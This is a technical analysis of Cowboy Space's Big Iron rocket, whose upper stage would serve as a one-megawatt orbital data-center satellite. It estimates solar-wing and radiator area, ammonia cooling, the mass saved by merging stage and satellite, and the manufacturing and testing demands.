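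Engineers have long used rocket stages as spacecraft and designed stages with satellite work in mind, as Lockheed did with Agena. Big Iron differs from its predecessors mainly in scale and in how much of the rocket depends on using the upper stage as a satellite.

| | Closest precedent | Big Iron, as designed |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | Skylab: more than 20 kW | About 1 MW |
| Working life of a stage that flew itself to orbit | Agena: about a year | Five years |
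| Number | 365 Agenas in 28 years | Up to 20,000 satellites |
| Launch vehicle | Agena: existing missiles, such as Thor and Atlas | A new rocket built around the stage |
| Waste heat | SCORE: radios insulated from the stage | Stage skin serves as the radiator |

Lockheed also mass-produced its Agena stages, but on a much smaller scale than Cowboy Space would need. Agenas flew at an average of 13 a year. If each Stampede satellite lasts five years, a full constellation of 20,000 would need 4,000 replacements a year, about 300 times the Agena's rate.

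NASA developed the Saturn V for the Apollo Moon landings, so designing a rocket around one payload is not entirely new. Big Iron is unusual because its main payload would be its own upper stage. Even on Big Iron Express flights, the customer's equipment would have to fit that stage.

Earlier spacecraft have also used their skin as a radiator. Apollo's service module, which had its own large engine and propellant tanks, carried radiators on its outer panels, but they handled only a few kilowatts. Big Iron would have to shed more than a hundred times as much heat through the skin of a stage that had recently held propellant, and no earlier stage came close to testing that.

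## Powering and cooling one megawatt with a rocket stage

A satellite that runs a megawatt of computers must collect that power as sunlight and shed nearly all of it as heat, and both require a lot of surface area. Judging by the published dimensions, Big Iron's solar wings look large enough to supply the power, but the skin of its upper stage looks too small to radiate the heat. At temperatures the chips could tolerate, the skin would shed perhaps 10 to 30% of the heat, and other radiators would have to handle the rest.

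### What the megawatt has to run

Five standard Vera Rubin racks hold 360 GPUs, compared with the 792 in Yaffe's June slides. One megawatt shared among 360 GPUs gives each about 2.8 kilowatts, including its share of the power for CPUs, memory and networking. Industry estimates for a full rack on the ground range from about 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on how hard the operator runs it. At those rates, five racks would draw 950 to 1,150 kilowatts, and the eleven racks needed for 792 GPUs would draw more than 2 megawatts.

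The October figure therefore fits the advertised power. The June figure also fits if the company was counting each GPU's two chips separately. In that case, 792 chips would be 396 GPUs, or five and a half racks, and the design has lost only about a tenth of its GPUs since June. The company might also have planned to run 792 full GPUs at less than half power. GPUs do more computing per watt when they run slowly, but this plan would need twice as many of the expensive processors.

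The hardware may not match a ground rack, because Cowboy Space plans to use Nvidia's module for orbit. When Warfield reported on the project for SatNews in May, the satellite design was unfinished, and Cowboy Space had told the FCC it would have to modify its license before starting service.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds 25% to the power requirement for the satellite's other equipment, so a satellite with 1 megawatt of computing needs 1.25 megawatts in total. Yaffe's slides describe the payload as 1 megawatt of computing "with associated power generation and cooling", which suggests that Big Iron's wings would also have to supply more than a megawatt.

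### The area of the solar wings

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces the Sun. A good silicon solar cell turns about 22% of that, or 299 watts, into electricity.

area = 1,000,000 W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.22) ≈ 3,340 m²

The more elaborate cells on many satellites are about 30% efficient and would need 2,450 square meters, but they cost far more per watt. Cowboy Space plans to make its own cells and had bought the machinery by June, according to Yaffe's slides. It was still choosing a type of cell, so the 22% efficiency is an assumption.

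The deployed satellite would measure 132 by 73 meters, an outline of 9,636 square meters, which is almost three times the calculated area. Two 60-meter wings would take up 120 meters of that length, leaving 12 for the stage and the hinges. If the wings were also 73 meters wide, they would cover 8,760 square meters and could in theory produce 2.6 megawatts.

Ordinary losses could account for much of the difference. Gaps between the cells might take up 10% of each wing, heat might reduce the cells' output by 10%, five years of radiation might reduce it by another 15%, and the wiring might waste 5%. The wings would then deliver about 196 watts per square meter at the end of the satellite's life. These figures are assumptions, but none is unusual.

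| Assumptions | Watts per m² | Area needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW, 30% cells, no losses | 408 | 2,450 m² |
| 1 MW, 22% cells, no losses | 299 | 3,340 m² |
| 1.25 MW, 22% cells, no losses | 299 | 4,170 m² |
| 1.25 MW, 22% cells, losses as above | 196 | 6,400 m² |
| 1 MW, at the output of the space station's original wings | 74 | 13,600 m² |

The last row shows how far real hardware can fall short of the simple calculation. Each of the International Space Station's original wings measures about 35 by 12 meters and produced about 31 kilowatts when new. The cells were only about 14% efficient and covered roughly half of that area. Modern wings do much better, but multiplying a wing's outline area by its cell efficiency is still likely to overestimate its power by a large margin.

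Cowboy Space might also have chosen cheaper, less efficient cells and used a larger area to make up the difference. The wings may instead be much narrower than 73 meters. Two 60-meter wings with a total area of 3,340 square meters would each be 28 meters wide, which is a plausible length for the stage they fold against. Something else, such as radiators, would then account for the rest of the 73 meters.

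The wings produce no power in the Earth's shadow. In a dawn-dusk orbit at 850 kilometers, the satellite would pass through shadow during about two months of the year, for up to 16 minutes per orbit. Keeping everything running through the longest eclipse would take about 330 kilowatt-hours, as much as four or five electric cars store. The satellite could carry a smaller battery and slow its computers during eclipses. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends software that forecasts sunlight and cooling and postpones or simplifies jobs to match.

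### Shedding heat in a vacuum

*Cowboy Space wants 20,000 satellites for Stampede* (Forrester, 2026) reports that the company proposes in its license application to use the freezing cold of space to cool its hardware. Space is cold in the sense that very little radiation arrives from most of the sky, but a vacuum is also an excellent insulator. A satellite has no surrounding air or water to carry away its heat, as a data center on the ground does, so it can only radiate the heat as infrared light.

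Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) treats even the energy that leaves in laser beams as negligible. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat a surface emits:

heat per square meter = ε × σ × T⁴

Here T is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), σ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, and ε is the emissivity, the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface emits at the same temperature. White radiator paint has an emissivity of about 0.9. At 330 K, or 57°C, a painted surface emits 605 watts per square meter, so shedding 1 megawatt takes about 1,650 square meters.

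A temperature of 330 K (57°C) is reasonable for these computers. Nvidia's ground-based Vera Rubin racks are designed to accept cooling water at 45°C, and the water leaves them about 10 to 20 degrees warmer. Without a heat pump, the radiator cannot be hotter than the liquid that heats it.

A hotter radiator could be much smaller, because the heat it emits grows with the fourth power of temperature. *Orbital Data Centers* calculates that going from 350 to 385 K shrinks the ideal area by a factor of 1.46. But the chip has to run even hotter than the radiator, because the temperature drops a few degrees at each step as heat flows from the chip to the cold plate (a metal block with channels for coolant), then to the coolant and finally to the radiator.

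*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) makes a more optimistic calculation. It assumes a radiator temperature of 370 K, citing Elon Musk's claim that GPUs are designed to run at that temperature, and finds that a 40-kilowatt satellite needs about 38 square meters of radiating surface. At that rate, a megawatt would need about 940 square meters. But the calculation leaves out emissivity, absorbed heat and the temperature drop between the chip and the radiator. The radiators in pictures of SpaceX's Starlink V2 Mini look two to three times smaller than the formula requires. The satellite may produce less heat than assumed, since its solar cells could be less efficient and some of its daytime power goes into batteries.

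Running hot also reduces performance. *Space-CIM* (2026) simulated a GPU with memory chips beside it and found that limited radiator capacity led to severe hot spots, which forced the GPU to slow down. The paper favors chips that compute inside the memory itself. Cowboy Space has chosen standard GPUs, so it would have to add cooling or accept slower computers.

Real radiators need more area than the basic law implies because they also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth, and because other parts of the satellite block some of their view of space. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, the paper that put the total load at 1.25 megawatts, assumes that a radiator at 350 K has 85% of a clear view and absorbs 150 watts per square meter. That leaves about 500 watts of net cooling per square meter, so the satellite needs 2,500 square meters of radiator.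 At 330 K, with the same assumptions, net cooling falls to 364 watts per square meter and the area rises to about 3,430 square meters.

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different design, in which each small computing node has its own radiator. A 2-by-3-meter panel sheds about 2 kilowatts while the electronics stay at about 80°C. Five hundred such panels would shed about a megawatt and cover 3,000 square meters.

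### How much of the heat the skin can take

Woodburn gives the length of the whole rocket, 86 meters, but not its width or the length of the upper stage. On 28 August the FCC asked the company for details including the size of the satellite, Nexithon Technologies reports. Any figure for the area of the skin is therefore based on a cylinder of assumed size.

A cylindrical stage 4 meters wide and 25 meters long, a little wider than a Falcon 9, would have a side area of 314 square meters. At 330 K, that surface would emit 190 kilowatts. To emit a full megawatt, it would have to run at about 500 K, or 227°C.

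Big Iron is probably more than 4 meters wide. Its engines could lift a rocket of about 940 tonnes, of which perhaps 870 would be propellant. That much liquid methane and oxygen would fill about 1,050 cubic meters. In a rocket 4 meters wide, the tanks alone would be 83 meters long, leaving 3 meters of the rocket's length for the engines, computers and nose. At 5 meters wide, already a very large load to move by road, the tanks would be about 53 meters long.

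A stage 5 meters wide and 30 meters long would have 471 square meters of skin, enough to emit 285 kilowatts at 330 K. To emit a megawatt, the skin would have to run at about 450 K. Lengthening the stage would not be enough to avoid this, because even a cylinder 5 meters wide and as long as the entire 86-meter rocket would have only 1,350 square meters of skin on its sides, less than the 1,650 needed at 330 K before any deductions.

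Sunlight and the solar arrays would substantially reduce the net heat the stage can shed. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the same side of the stage could face the Sun for months. With fresh white paint, which absorbs about a fifth of the sunlight, the larger stage would take in about 40 kilowatts, and paint tends to darken with age, which would increase the absorption. *AI Infrastructure in Space* also lists blockage by solar arrays among the limits on a radiator. If two broad wings extend from opposite sides of the stage, a simple geometric estimate is that they would block about 18% of the skin's view of space. The wings are warm, so they would also radiate heat toward it. At a net 364 watts per square meter, the two assumed stages would shed only about 115 and 170 kilowatts.

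All of this assumes that the stage has paint or a similar coating. Bare stainless steel has an emissivity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, depending on its finish, so an unpainted stage would emit at most a third as much heat. The coating would have to stay on while the tanks are full of very cold propellant and the rocket is climbing through the atmosphere.

The skin cannot run at 450 or 500 K (177 or 227°C), because the chips would have to be hotter still, and they normally slow down or shut off at around 100°C. The coolant, ammonia, also cannot exist as a liquid above 132°C at any pressure.

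A heat pump could, in principle, make the radiator hotter than the chips. Like a refrigerator, it uses electricity to move heat from a cooler place to a warmer one. On the 5-by-30-meter stage, a perfect heat pump would need about 520 kilowatts, and the skin would have to shed that as heat too, at about 500 K. A pump with half the ideal efficiency would need about 1.4 megawatts, more than the computers use.

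So the skin can serve as a radiator, but not as the only one. This is consistent with Yaffe's June slides, which include a picture of the satellite with "Radiators" labeled as a separate feature, next to the solar wings. Neither the slides nor Woodburn's October report gives a radiator area or temperature. The company may have changed the design between the two, but a satellite with a megawatt of computers would need the extra surface in either version.

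Some of that surface could still come from the rocket. Sections of the hull that do not hold propellant, such as the nose, could swing open and radiate from both faces, but the walls of the tanks, which make up most of an upper stage, could not. Folding panels are the more familiar solution. For a total load of 1.25 megawatts at 330 K, the larger stage would need about 1,480 square meters of panels radiating from both sides, in addition to its skin. The panels and 6,400 square meters of solar wings would together fit inside the published outline with room to spare.

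On these figures, Yaffe's argument about launching the same metal twice applies to only a small part of the radiator, which limits how much mass the skin can save.

### Moving the heat with ammonia

The racks are concentrated in one part of the stage and the radiating surface is spread over the rest, so something has to carry the heat between them. The International Space Station is the best working example. Inside its modules, water picks up heat from the equipment and passes it to liquid ammonia through heat exchangers mounted outside, which keeps the poisonous ammonia away from the crew. Pumps push the ammonia through tubes in large white panels, where it cools before returning to the heat exchangers.

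The station has two of these main loops, each able to shed 35 kilowatts. Their six radiators each measure roughly 23 by 3.4 meters and total about 475 square meters. Big Iron would have to move at least fourteen times as much heat, but it would need less than fourteen times the area because the station's ammonia runs much colder, only a few degrees above freezing when it reaches the modules.

Ammonia is a good coolant because it carries a lot of heat for its weight and is far less likely than water to freeze in an idle radiator. If the ammonia warmed by 15 degrees as it passed the computers, the pumps would need to circulate about 14 kilograms per second to remove a megawatt of heat. Letting it boil would cut the flow to about 1 kilogram per second, since boiling absorbs far more heat than warming. However, a boiling loop is harder to control in weightlessness because vapor does not rise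 out of the liquid. The International Space Station keeps its ammonia liquid.

At 330 K, ammonia stays liquid only under a pressure of about 24 atmospheres. A rocket's main tanks typically hold a few atmospheres, and a 5-meter tank with walls 3 millimeters thick would burst well below 24. Cowboy Space would therefore have to run the warm ammonia through narrow pipes, which can withstand the pressure, instead of filling an empty propellant tank with it and letting the tank wall radiate the heat.

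The racks would probably also need their own coolant loop, because chip makers usually build cold plates from copper, which ammonia can corrode. Vera Rubin racks are already fully liquid-cooled, which helps because fans can't cool anything in a vacuum. A separate water-based loop inside the racks, as on the space station, would avoid the corrosion but add another heat exchanger and a temperature drop of a few degrees.

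The station's cooling record is good for a system that has run for two decades, but it has depended on repairs. In July 2010 the pump in one main loop failed, and the station lost half of its main cooling. The crew switched off equipment, and two astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. A valve in the same loop failed in December 2013, and astronauts replaced the whole pump unit in two spacewalks. A smaller loop, which cools part of the power system, leaked slowly for years. In May 2013 the crew saw flakes of frozen ammonia drifting from it, and two days later astronauts went out to install a new pump.

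A Stampede satellite would instead need backup pumps already connected, with valves that could switch between them automatically. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, the same 2026 paper, calculates that a 25-kilogram computing unit drawing 5 kilowatts warms by about 0.4 degrees per second after losing its cooling. At that rate, a safety margin of 25 degrees is gone in about a minute. Controllers on the ground could not be relied on to react in time, so the hardware would have to cut its own power.

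### Steel walls and small holes

Stainless steel is an awkward material for a radiator because it conducts heat only about a tenth as well as common aluminum alloys. Heat passes easily through the wall, which is only a few millimeters thick, but it doesn't spread well sideways from a pipe. The steel midway between two pipes is therefore cooler than the steel next to them and radiates less heat.

For a wall that emits heat evenly, the temperature drop from a pipe to the midpoint is:

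temperature drop = heat per square meter × (pipe spacing)² ÷ (8 × conductivity × thickness)

With pipes 20 centimeters apart on a 3-millimeter steel wall emitting 605 watts per square meter, the formula gives a temperature drop of about 67 degrees. In practice, the wall between the pipes would cool and emit much less than 605 watts per square meter. With an aluminum wall of the same thickness, the drop would be about 6 degrees. Halving the pipe spacing on the steel wall to 10 centimeters reduces the drop to 17 degrees, but a stage of 5 by 30 meters would then need nearly 5 kilometers of pipe. Aluminum strips or graphite sheets could spread the heat with less piping. The tether design uses graphite in its panels for this purpose.

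More pipe also means more places for a leak. In December 2022 a Soyuz capsule docked at the station sprayed its coolant into space through a hole less than a millimeter across, which Russia's space agency blamed on a micrometeoroid. The capsule's three passengers had to wait for a replacement to bring them home. Big Iron's radiators would be far larger targets and would spend five years in a part of space with a lot of debris.

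The hull's steel skin, several millimeters thick, would protect pipes fixed to its inside far better than a thin folding panel would. In the tank sections, though, those pipes would sit in liquid oxygen or fuel during launch. Pipes on the outside would avoid this but lose the protection. The easiest place for the pipes is inside the computer section, which is dry and closed, but it accounts for only a fraction of the skin's area.

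Engineers could use heat pipes in the folding panels. These are sealed tubes in which a small amount of fluid boils at the warm end and condenses at the cold end. A puncture would then disable only one tube. The main loop would still have to bring heat to the tubes, but much less of its pipe would be exposed to impacts.

A different kind of shared structure would avoid most of this plumbing. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the solar array, between the cells and a radiator on the back. The satellite would be a long row of thousands of these panels, with no pumps. A panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight and emits from both faces settles at about 330 K, even though all of its electricity turns back into heat within the panel, so the area that collects the power is also enough to cool the computers.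 Big Iron's wings also cover thousands of square meters, but its chips sit in racks inside the stage. To use the wings as radiators, Cowboy Space would have to send coolant through 60 meters of unfolding structure.

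## How much mass the combined design saves

Joseph Yaffe argues that the operator of a separate satellite pays twice to lift the same metal. Cowboy Space has not published a mass budget, so any figure for the saving is an estimate. In the example below, the combined design saves about 1.3 tonnes out of 25, enough for roughly 8% more computing. Almost none of the saving comes from using the skin as a radiator. The combined design could even be heavier than the usual separate satellite if it keeps a long steel hull around its computers.

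### Why upper-stage mass is so expensive

For an upper stage, the rocket equation can be rearranged to give the mass that reaches orbit:

mass at engine shutdown = propellant ÷ (e^(delta-v ÷ exhaust speed) − 1)

If Big Iron's upper stage has to supply 5.7 kilometers per second with an exhaust speed of 3.6, the part in brackets is 3.87. Burning 97 tonnes of propellant would then bring 25 tonnes to orbit, whatever those 25 tonnes consist of. The payload is what remains after subtracting the stage:

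payload = mass at engine shutdown − dry mass of the stage − leftover propellant

Each kilogram added to the upper stage reduces the payload by one kilogram. On a rocket of Big Iron's probable size, a kilogram added to the first stage would reduce the payload by only about 0.1 to 0.2 kilograms, depending on how much propellant that stage needs to fly back.

The nose cone, or fairing, drops away early in the upper stage's burn, so each kilogram of it reduces the payload by only about 0.1 kilograms. A 2.5-tonne fairing would reduce it by about 250 kilograms. Both designs need some cover for the folded solar wings, so the example leaves the fairing out.

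### A worked example

Suppose 25,000 kilograms reach orbit in both designs and the launch-then-deploy satellite has one megawatt of computing. The masses in the table are assumptions, chosen to be plausible but fairly light.

- **Stage:** Outside estimates put Falcon 9's empty upper stage at about 4 tonnes. Big Iron's would be wider and made of steel, so the example allows 6 tonnes, including leftover propellant.
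- **Solar wings:** 6,400 square meters at 1 kilogram per square meter. That works out at about 195 watts per kilogram, better than the 100 to 150 typical of large flexible wings today.
- **Radiators:** about 1,720 square meters of panels that radiate from both faces, at 2.5 kilograms per square meter.
- **Computers:** five racks at 800 kilograms each. An earlier Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs weighs about 1,360 kilograms on the ground, so this assumes that Cowboy Space can strip out a lot of metal.

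| Part | Launch-then-deploy (kg) | Integrated stage (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, main engine, thrust structure, leftover propellant | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Stage's own steering and electronics | 500 | 100 |
| Adapter and release mechanism | 300 | 0 |
| Satellite frame | 1,700 | 900 |
| Satellite's steering, communications, thrusters and ammonia | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| Solar wings | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Radiator panels | 4,300 | 4,100 |
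| Pipes and coating on the stage's skin | 0 | 200 |
| Computers | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Power equipment, small batteries, pumps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Freed for more computing | — | 1,300 |
| **Total at engine shutdown** | **25,000** | **25,000** |

The wings, radiators, computers and power equipment together weigh 15.7 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing. The 1,300 kilograms saved would therefore support about 80 more kilowatts of computing.

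### Which parts the two vehicles share

The combined design saves mass only on parts that the upper stage and a separate satellite would each have needed. It saves none on the tanks and engine, the heaviest parts of the stage, because a satellite has no equivalent of either, so an operator that launches a satellite and then deploys it also lifts them only once.

Data Center Frontier lists payload adapters, satellite buses and redundant structures as the parts Cowboy Space hopes to eliminate. The combined design needs no adapter because the satellite doesn't separate from the upper stage. One set of flight computers and small thrusters could also serve both the ascent and the years in orbit, if the company builds it to satellite standards. But most of a satellite bus is solar wings, radiators and steering equipment, which the integrated stage still needs.

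The combined design also has to keep part of the frame. A single Clydesdale engine at full power would accelerate a 25-tonne upper stage at more than five times gravity just before shutdown. The racks and folded wings would need strong mounts to survive that, whether or not they later separated from the stage.

Under more generous assumptions, the saving rises to about 2.7 tonnes, or 11% of the mass in orbit. This assumes that the combined design removes the whole frame and all of the stage's separate electronics, that the pipes on the skin weigh nothing, and that the satellite needs no extra ammonia. Saving much more would be hard without changing the wings, radiators or computers themselves, and those changes would also help a separate satellite. Making the wings a fifth lighter would save about as much mass as the whole merger does in the table.

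Yaffe compared the combined design with "a small satellite with GPUs on it", and his argument is stronger against small satellites. Four satellites of 250 kilowatts each, the size SpaceX plans for Starmind, would need four frames and four sets of steering and communications equipment. But this need not waste much mass, since SpaceX already launches its Starlink internet satellites in flat stacks held together by rods, without a separate adapter for each one.

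### How much radiator the skin can replace

The area of the upper stage's skin limits how much radiator it can replace. Because the skin radiates from only one side, each square meter replaces at most half a square meter of two-sided radiator panel.

In the example, the tanks and the short steel sections above and below them form a cylinder about 11 meters long and 5 meters wide, with a side area of 173 square meters. The sides would shed 63 kilowatts, about a twentieth of the total heat, at the net cooling rate of 364 watts per square meter used earlier for a radiator at 57°C. They would replace 86 square meters of radiator panels, which weigh about 215 kilograms.

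However, the skin needs its own pipes. Spaced 10 centimeters apart on the steel, they would total about 1.7 kilometers in length. Narrow pipes filled with ammonia might weigh 0.08 to 0.16 kilograms per meter, depending on the metal, for a total of 140 to 280 kilograms, which is enough to cancel the saving from the panels.

Using the skin as a radiator would save more mass if the panels it replaced were heavier. Each of the International Space Station's main radiators weighs about 1.1 tonnes, or 14 kilograms per square meter. If Big Iron's panels were that heavy, using the skin would save about a tonne, but the satellite would need about 24 tonnes of radiators in total, leaving almost no mass for the rest of the vehicle. With panels light enough to make a one-megawatt satellite practical, using the skin saves very little mass.

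### The hull around the computers

A longer hull would have more area, but steel adds a lot of mass for the area it provides. At 5 meters wide, 97 tonnes of methane and oxygen would fill only about 6 meters of tank. A 30-meter upper stage on Big Iron would therefore be mostly space for the computers and folded wings, whereas an ordinary upper stage is mostly tank. About 19 meters of its length would lie beyond the 11-meter section counted above.

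Cowboy Space has not explained whether the outer wall of that space drops away like a fairing or stays on as part of the satellite. If it stays on, the satellite would carry a 19-meter hull, which would weigh about 4.7 tonnes in 2-millimeter steel. The hull could replace the remaining frame and the fairing, and it would radiate some heat, but together those benefits are equivalent to only about 1.2 tonnes of payload. That would take the combined design from 1.3 tonnes lighter than launch-then-deploy to about 2 tonnes heavier.

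The two designs would have the same mass if the hull were about 1 millimeter thick. The Atlas missile that carried Project SCORE had steel walls that thin in places, but it needed internal pressure to keep them from crumpling. A hull around computers would need stiffeners, which add mass, unless the company sealed and pressurized it.

A steel hull also provides shielding. Two millimeters of steel blocks about as much radiation as 6 millimeters of aluminum, and it would stop many small pieces of debris. A separate satellite could get the same protection with less mass by shielding only the racks. Five racks packed side by side have an outer surface of about 26 square meters, so a steel box of that thickness around them would weigh about 400 kilograms.

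### Carrying the engine for five years

Big Iron's satellite would carry its main engine, thrust structure and empty tanks for its whole working life. In the example, these make up more than a fifth of its mass. The tanks are far larger than the satellite needs, because its few hundred kilograms of ammonia would fit in a tank of about one cubic meter.

Keeping the stage hardware attached adds no mass at launch, since both designs lift the same stage, but the satellite then needs more propellant for every later change of orbit, including avoiding debris and descending at the end of its life. If the satellite used electric ammonia thrusters to climb from 300 to 850 kilometers, moving the 5,500 kilograms of stage hardware would take about 200 kilograms of extra ammonia. A separate satellite could leave that hardware in the lower orbit. The extra bulk would also make the combined satellite harder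 to turn.

The bigger sacrifice may be that the stage cannot be reused, although making an upper stage able to land also adds mass. In a May SpaceNews article reposted by isstracker.pl, Bhatt described the design as "optimized for mass efficiency and performance" and said the company was not pursuing reuse for its own sake. Based on the numbers here, the gain in mass efficiency is modest, so much of the case for giving up reuse has to rest on cheaper manufacturing or control of the launch schedule.

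### What the 15,000 kilograms include

Cowboy Space's published masses could mean either a saving or a loss, because it is unclear whether the capacity of more than 15,000 kilograms that Woodburn reported in October includes the stage itself. SatNews gave the May range of 20,000 to 25,000 kilograms as the weight of each satellite, but the article reposted by isstracker.pl, which appeared six days earlier and drew on emails from Bhatt, gave it as the rocket's payload capacity to orbit.

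Descriptions of the payload also differ. Via Satellite wrote that the payload is the upper stage, which would include the stage's mass in the figure. Reim wrote that Cowboy Space would integrate a data center payload into the upper stage, which would exclude the stage's mass. *Cowboy Space proposes 20,000 satellite orbital data center constellation* (2026) reports that the license application gave few details beyond the satellites' orbits. Yaffe's June slides give the power and the number of GPUs but no mass.

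The rocket's size allows a rough check, assuming that it weighs 940 tonnes at liftoff, that its empty first stage weighs 50 tonnes, and that reaching the planned orbit takes a total velocity change of 10.2 kilometers per second. If the first stage keeps 80 tonnes of propellant to return to the launch site, about 24 tonnes would reach orbit. If it keeps only 40 tonnes and lands at sea, about 32 tonnes would. Both estimates are well above 15 tonnes.

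The mass budget also suggests that 15,000 kilograms is not the weight of the complete satellite. If it were, a 6-tonne stage would leave only 9 tonnes for everything else, which weighs about 18 tonnes in the worked example. Halving that would require much lighter wings, radiators and computers.

So the October figure probably leaves out the stage. An outside customer of Big Iron Express would also want a figure that excludes the stage, to know how much equipment the rocket can carry. But even 15,000 kilograms would be ambiguous to that customer, because the company has not said whether the wings and radiators that serve the customer's equipment count toward the 15,000 kilograms.

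If the figure does leave out the stage, the May and October numbers may describe the same rocket flying to different orbits. A 15-tonne payload and a 6-tonne stage make 21 tonnes in a dawn-dusk orbit at 850 kilometers. Reaching a low orbit by launching eastward takes about 0.8 kilometers per second less, so with the same propellant the rocket could carry about 21 tonnes of payload there, within the 20 to 25 tonnes given in May.

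SatNews's figure could also be right, by coincidence, because 15 tonnes of equipment and a 6-tonne stage would weigh 21 tonnes together. To fit a megawatt of computing into that total, Cowboy Space would have to make the wings, radiators, computers and power equipment about 17% lighter than in the worked example, which is ambitious but does not require a breakthrough in any one part.

### Power per kilogram

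Engineers compare such designs by specific power, the electrical power divided by the mass. At one megawatt, a mass of 15,000 kilograms gives 67 watts per kilogram, and a mass of 20,000 to 25,000 kilograms gives 40 to 50. If the lower mass excludes the upper stage and the higher one includes it, both figures describe the same satellite.

Both of the best-known rival plans use satellites that are separate from the rocket. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* describes Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, which would put Google's own AI chips in dawn-dusk orbit. It also describes SpaceX's application for up to a million data-center satellites. For comparison, Google's paper on Suncatcher used SpaceX's existing Starlink V2 Mini, a 575-kilogram satellite with about 28 kilowatts of power. When SpaceX took over the AI company xAI in February 2026, it described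 future satellites with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton.

| Design | Watts per kg | Includes an upper stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Big Iron, 1 MW and 15,000 kg | 67 | Probably not |
| Big Iron, with an assumed 6-tonne stage | 48 | Yes |
| Big Iron, 1 MW and 20,000 to 25,000 kg | 40 to 50 | Unclear |
| Starlink V2 Mini, Google's yardstick | 49 | No |
| SpaceX's target for orbital data centers | About 100 | No |

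The Starlink figure comes from a satellite that is already flying, while the others are targets. It also favors Starlink, because it uses the 28 kilowatts the solar arrays can generate, and because the satellite carries antennas instead of GPU racks and the large radiators they need.

Big Iron's 67 watts per kilogram is the fairest figure to compare with those for SpaceX's satellites, which also exclude the stage that launched them. A rocket carrying 15,000 kilograms of separate satellites would put up about 730 kilowatts at the Starlink's specific power, about a quarter less than Big Iron's megawatt. At SpaceX's target of 100 watts per kilogram, the same mass would supply 1.5 megawatts, and the operator could still try to recover the upper stage.

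## Building rocket and data center on one assembly line

The combined design saves only a modest amount of mass, so manufacturing may be the better argument for it. Cowboy Space would build one vehicle in one factory, while other operators build a satellite and an upper stage separately and join them at the launch site. But every satellite would need a new upper stage and its own launch, so keeping 20,000 satellites in orbit would take about 11 of each a day. SpaceX, the world's busiest launch company, used a new Falcon 9 upper stage about every two days in 2025.

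### Fitting the computers in the factory

In a launch-then-deploy mission, the satellite maker tests the finished satellite, packs it in a clean container and ships it to the launch site. Technicians there check it again, load its propellant, bolt it to an adapter, close the nose cone around it and attach the package to the rocket. For a large satellite, this usually takes several weeks.

Yaffe's June slides reduce the process to three steps: workers fit the GPUs to the second stage on the assembly line, the rocket launches, and the company commissions the satellite. Crews would still have to stack the stage on its booster and load propellant, ammonia, and nitrogen, but they would not have to ship, fuel, or attach a separate satellite. Because the rockets and satellites would be identical, one engineering analysis could serve hundreds of flights.

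SpaceX already gets much of this benefit from Starlink, even though its satellites are separate from the rocket's upper stage. It builds both the rocket and the satellites, and it launches nearly the same combination repeatedly. So part of the gain Cowboy Space expects comes from building both and repeating the design, which doesn't require merging them.

The single line would have to meet the standards of three industries. Rocket builders weld large tanks, test them under pressure and keep oil out of the oxygen system, where it can ignite. Satellite builders work in clean rooms because a thin film of dirt can spoil a telescope or a solar cell. Server makers guard against static electricity, check every coolant joint and run new machines at full load to find the ones that fail early. The obvious order is to weld and pressure-test the stage, then clean it and install the computers near the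 end.

The full-load run matters more for a satellite than for a data center on the ground, where technicians can replace bad parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly half of them from faults in the GPUs or their memory. Nobody could replace those parts in orbit. But the test needs a megawatt of electricity per stage, plus external cooling, because folded radiators in a warm factory can't remove enough heat. If each of 11 stages a day ran for 48 hours, the factory would draw about 22 megawatts for this test alone.

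A shared line also means that late data-center parts can delay the rocket. In launch-then-deploy, a rocket can fly another customer's satellite if the first one is late, but an integrated stage cannot fly without its cold plates. Mass production reduces this risk, because workers could replace a faulty stage with the next identical one. The greater danger is a problem common to every stage, such as a bad batch of power supplies or a flawed weld.

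Design changes are harder still, because Nvidia brings out new data-center hardware about once a year, while rocket builders avoid changes that can require new tests. Yaffe's slides describe the payload as "hardware agnostic", so the company apparently wants a stage that can take whatever chips are current. That would require fixed limits on weight, power, coolant and size that future racks could meet. Nvidia has already announced a later rack, Kyber, that would draw around 600 kilowatts. A one-megawatt satellite could not run two at full power, and a stage laid out for five smaller racks would need new mounts and pipes.

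Cowboy Space could put the computers in a module and bolt it to a finished tank section late in production. Changing the racks would then not require changes to most of the stage. But the more self-contained the module, the more it would resemble an ordinary satellite that never separates from its rocket, and its own frame and connections would add back some of the mass saved by combining the two.

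### Testing a stage with chips aboard

SpaceX fires Falcon 9 stages on a test stand in Texas before it sends them to the launch site. If an ordinary upper stage explodes there, the company loses the stage and perhaps the stand. If a Big Iron upper stage exploded in a similar test, Cowboy Space could also lose the data center.

In September 2016, a Falcon 9 exploded on its pad as crews loaded propellant for a test firing, destroying the Israeli satellite Amos-6, which was already on top. Investigators traced the accident to a helium bottle in the upper stage. In June 2025, a Starship upper stage exploded on a test stand before its engines could light, after a nitrogen bottle near the nose failed. Big Iron's upper stage would also carry pressurized nitrogen, and its computers would be permanently attached.

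Firing the stage before installing the computers would protect them. But workers would then have to open a stage that had passed its test and add coolant and electrical connections that had not been through a firing. Testing the complete stage would catch more faults but put more hardware at risk. Cowboy Space could test the first few stages complete and, once production was steady, test only engines and occasional complete stages. It might have to make that change at 11 stages a day, because firing every stage would require 22 stands if each firing occupied a stand for two days.

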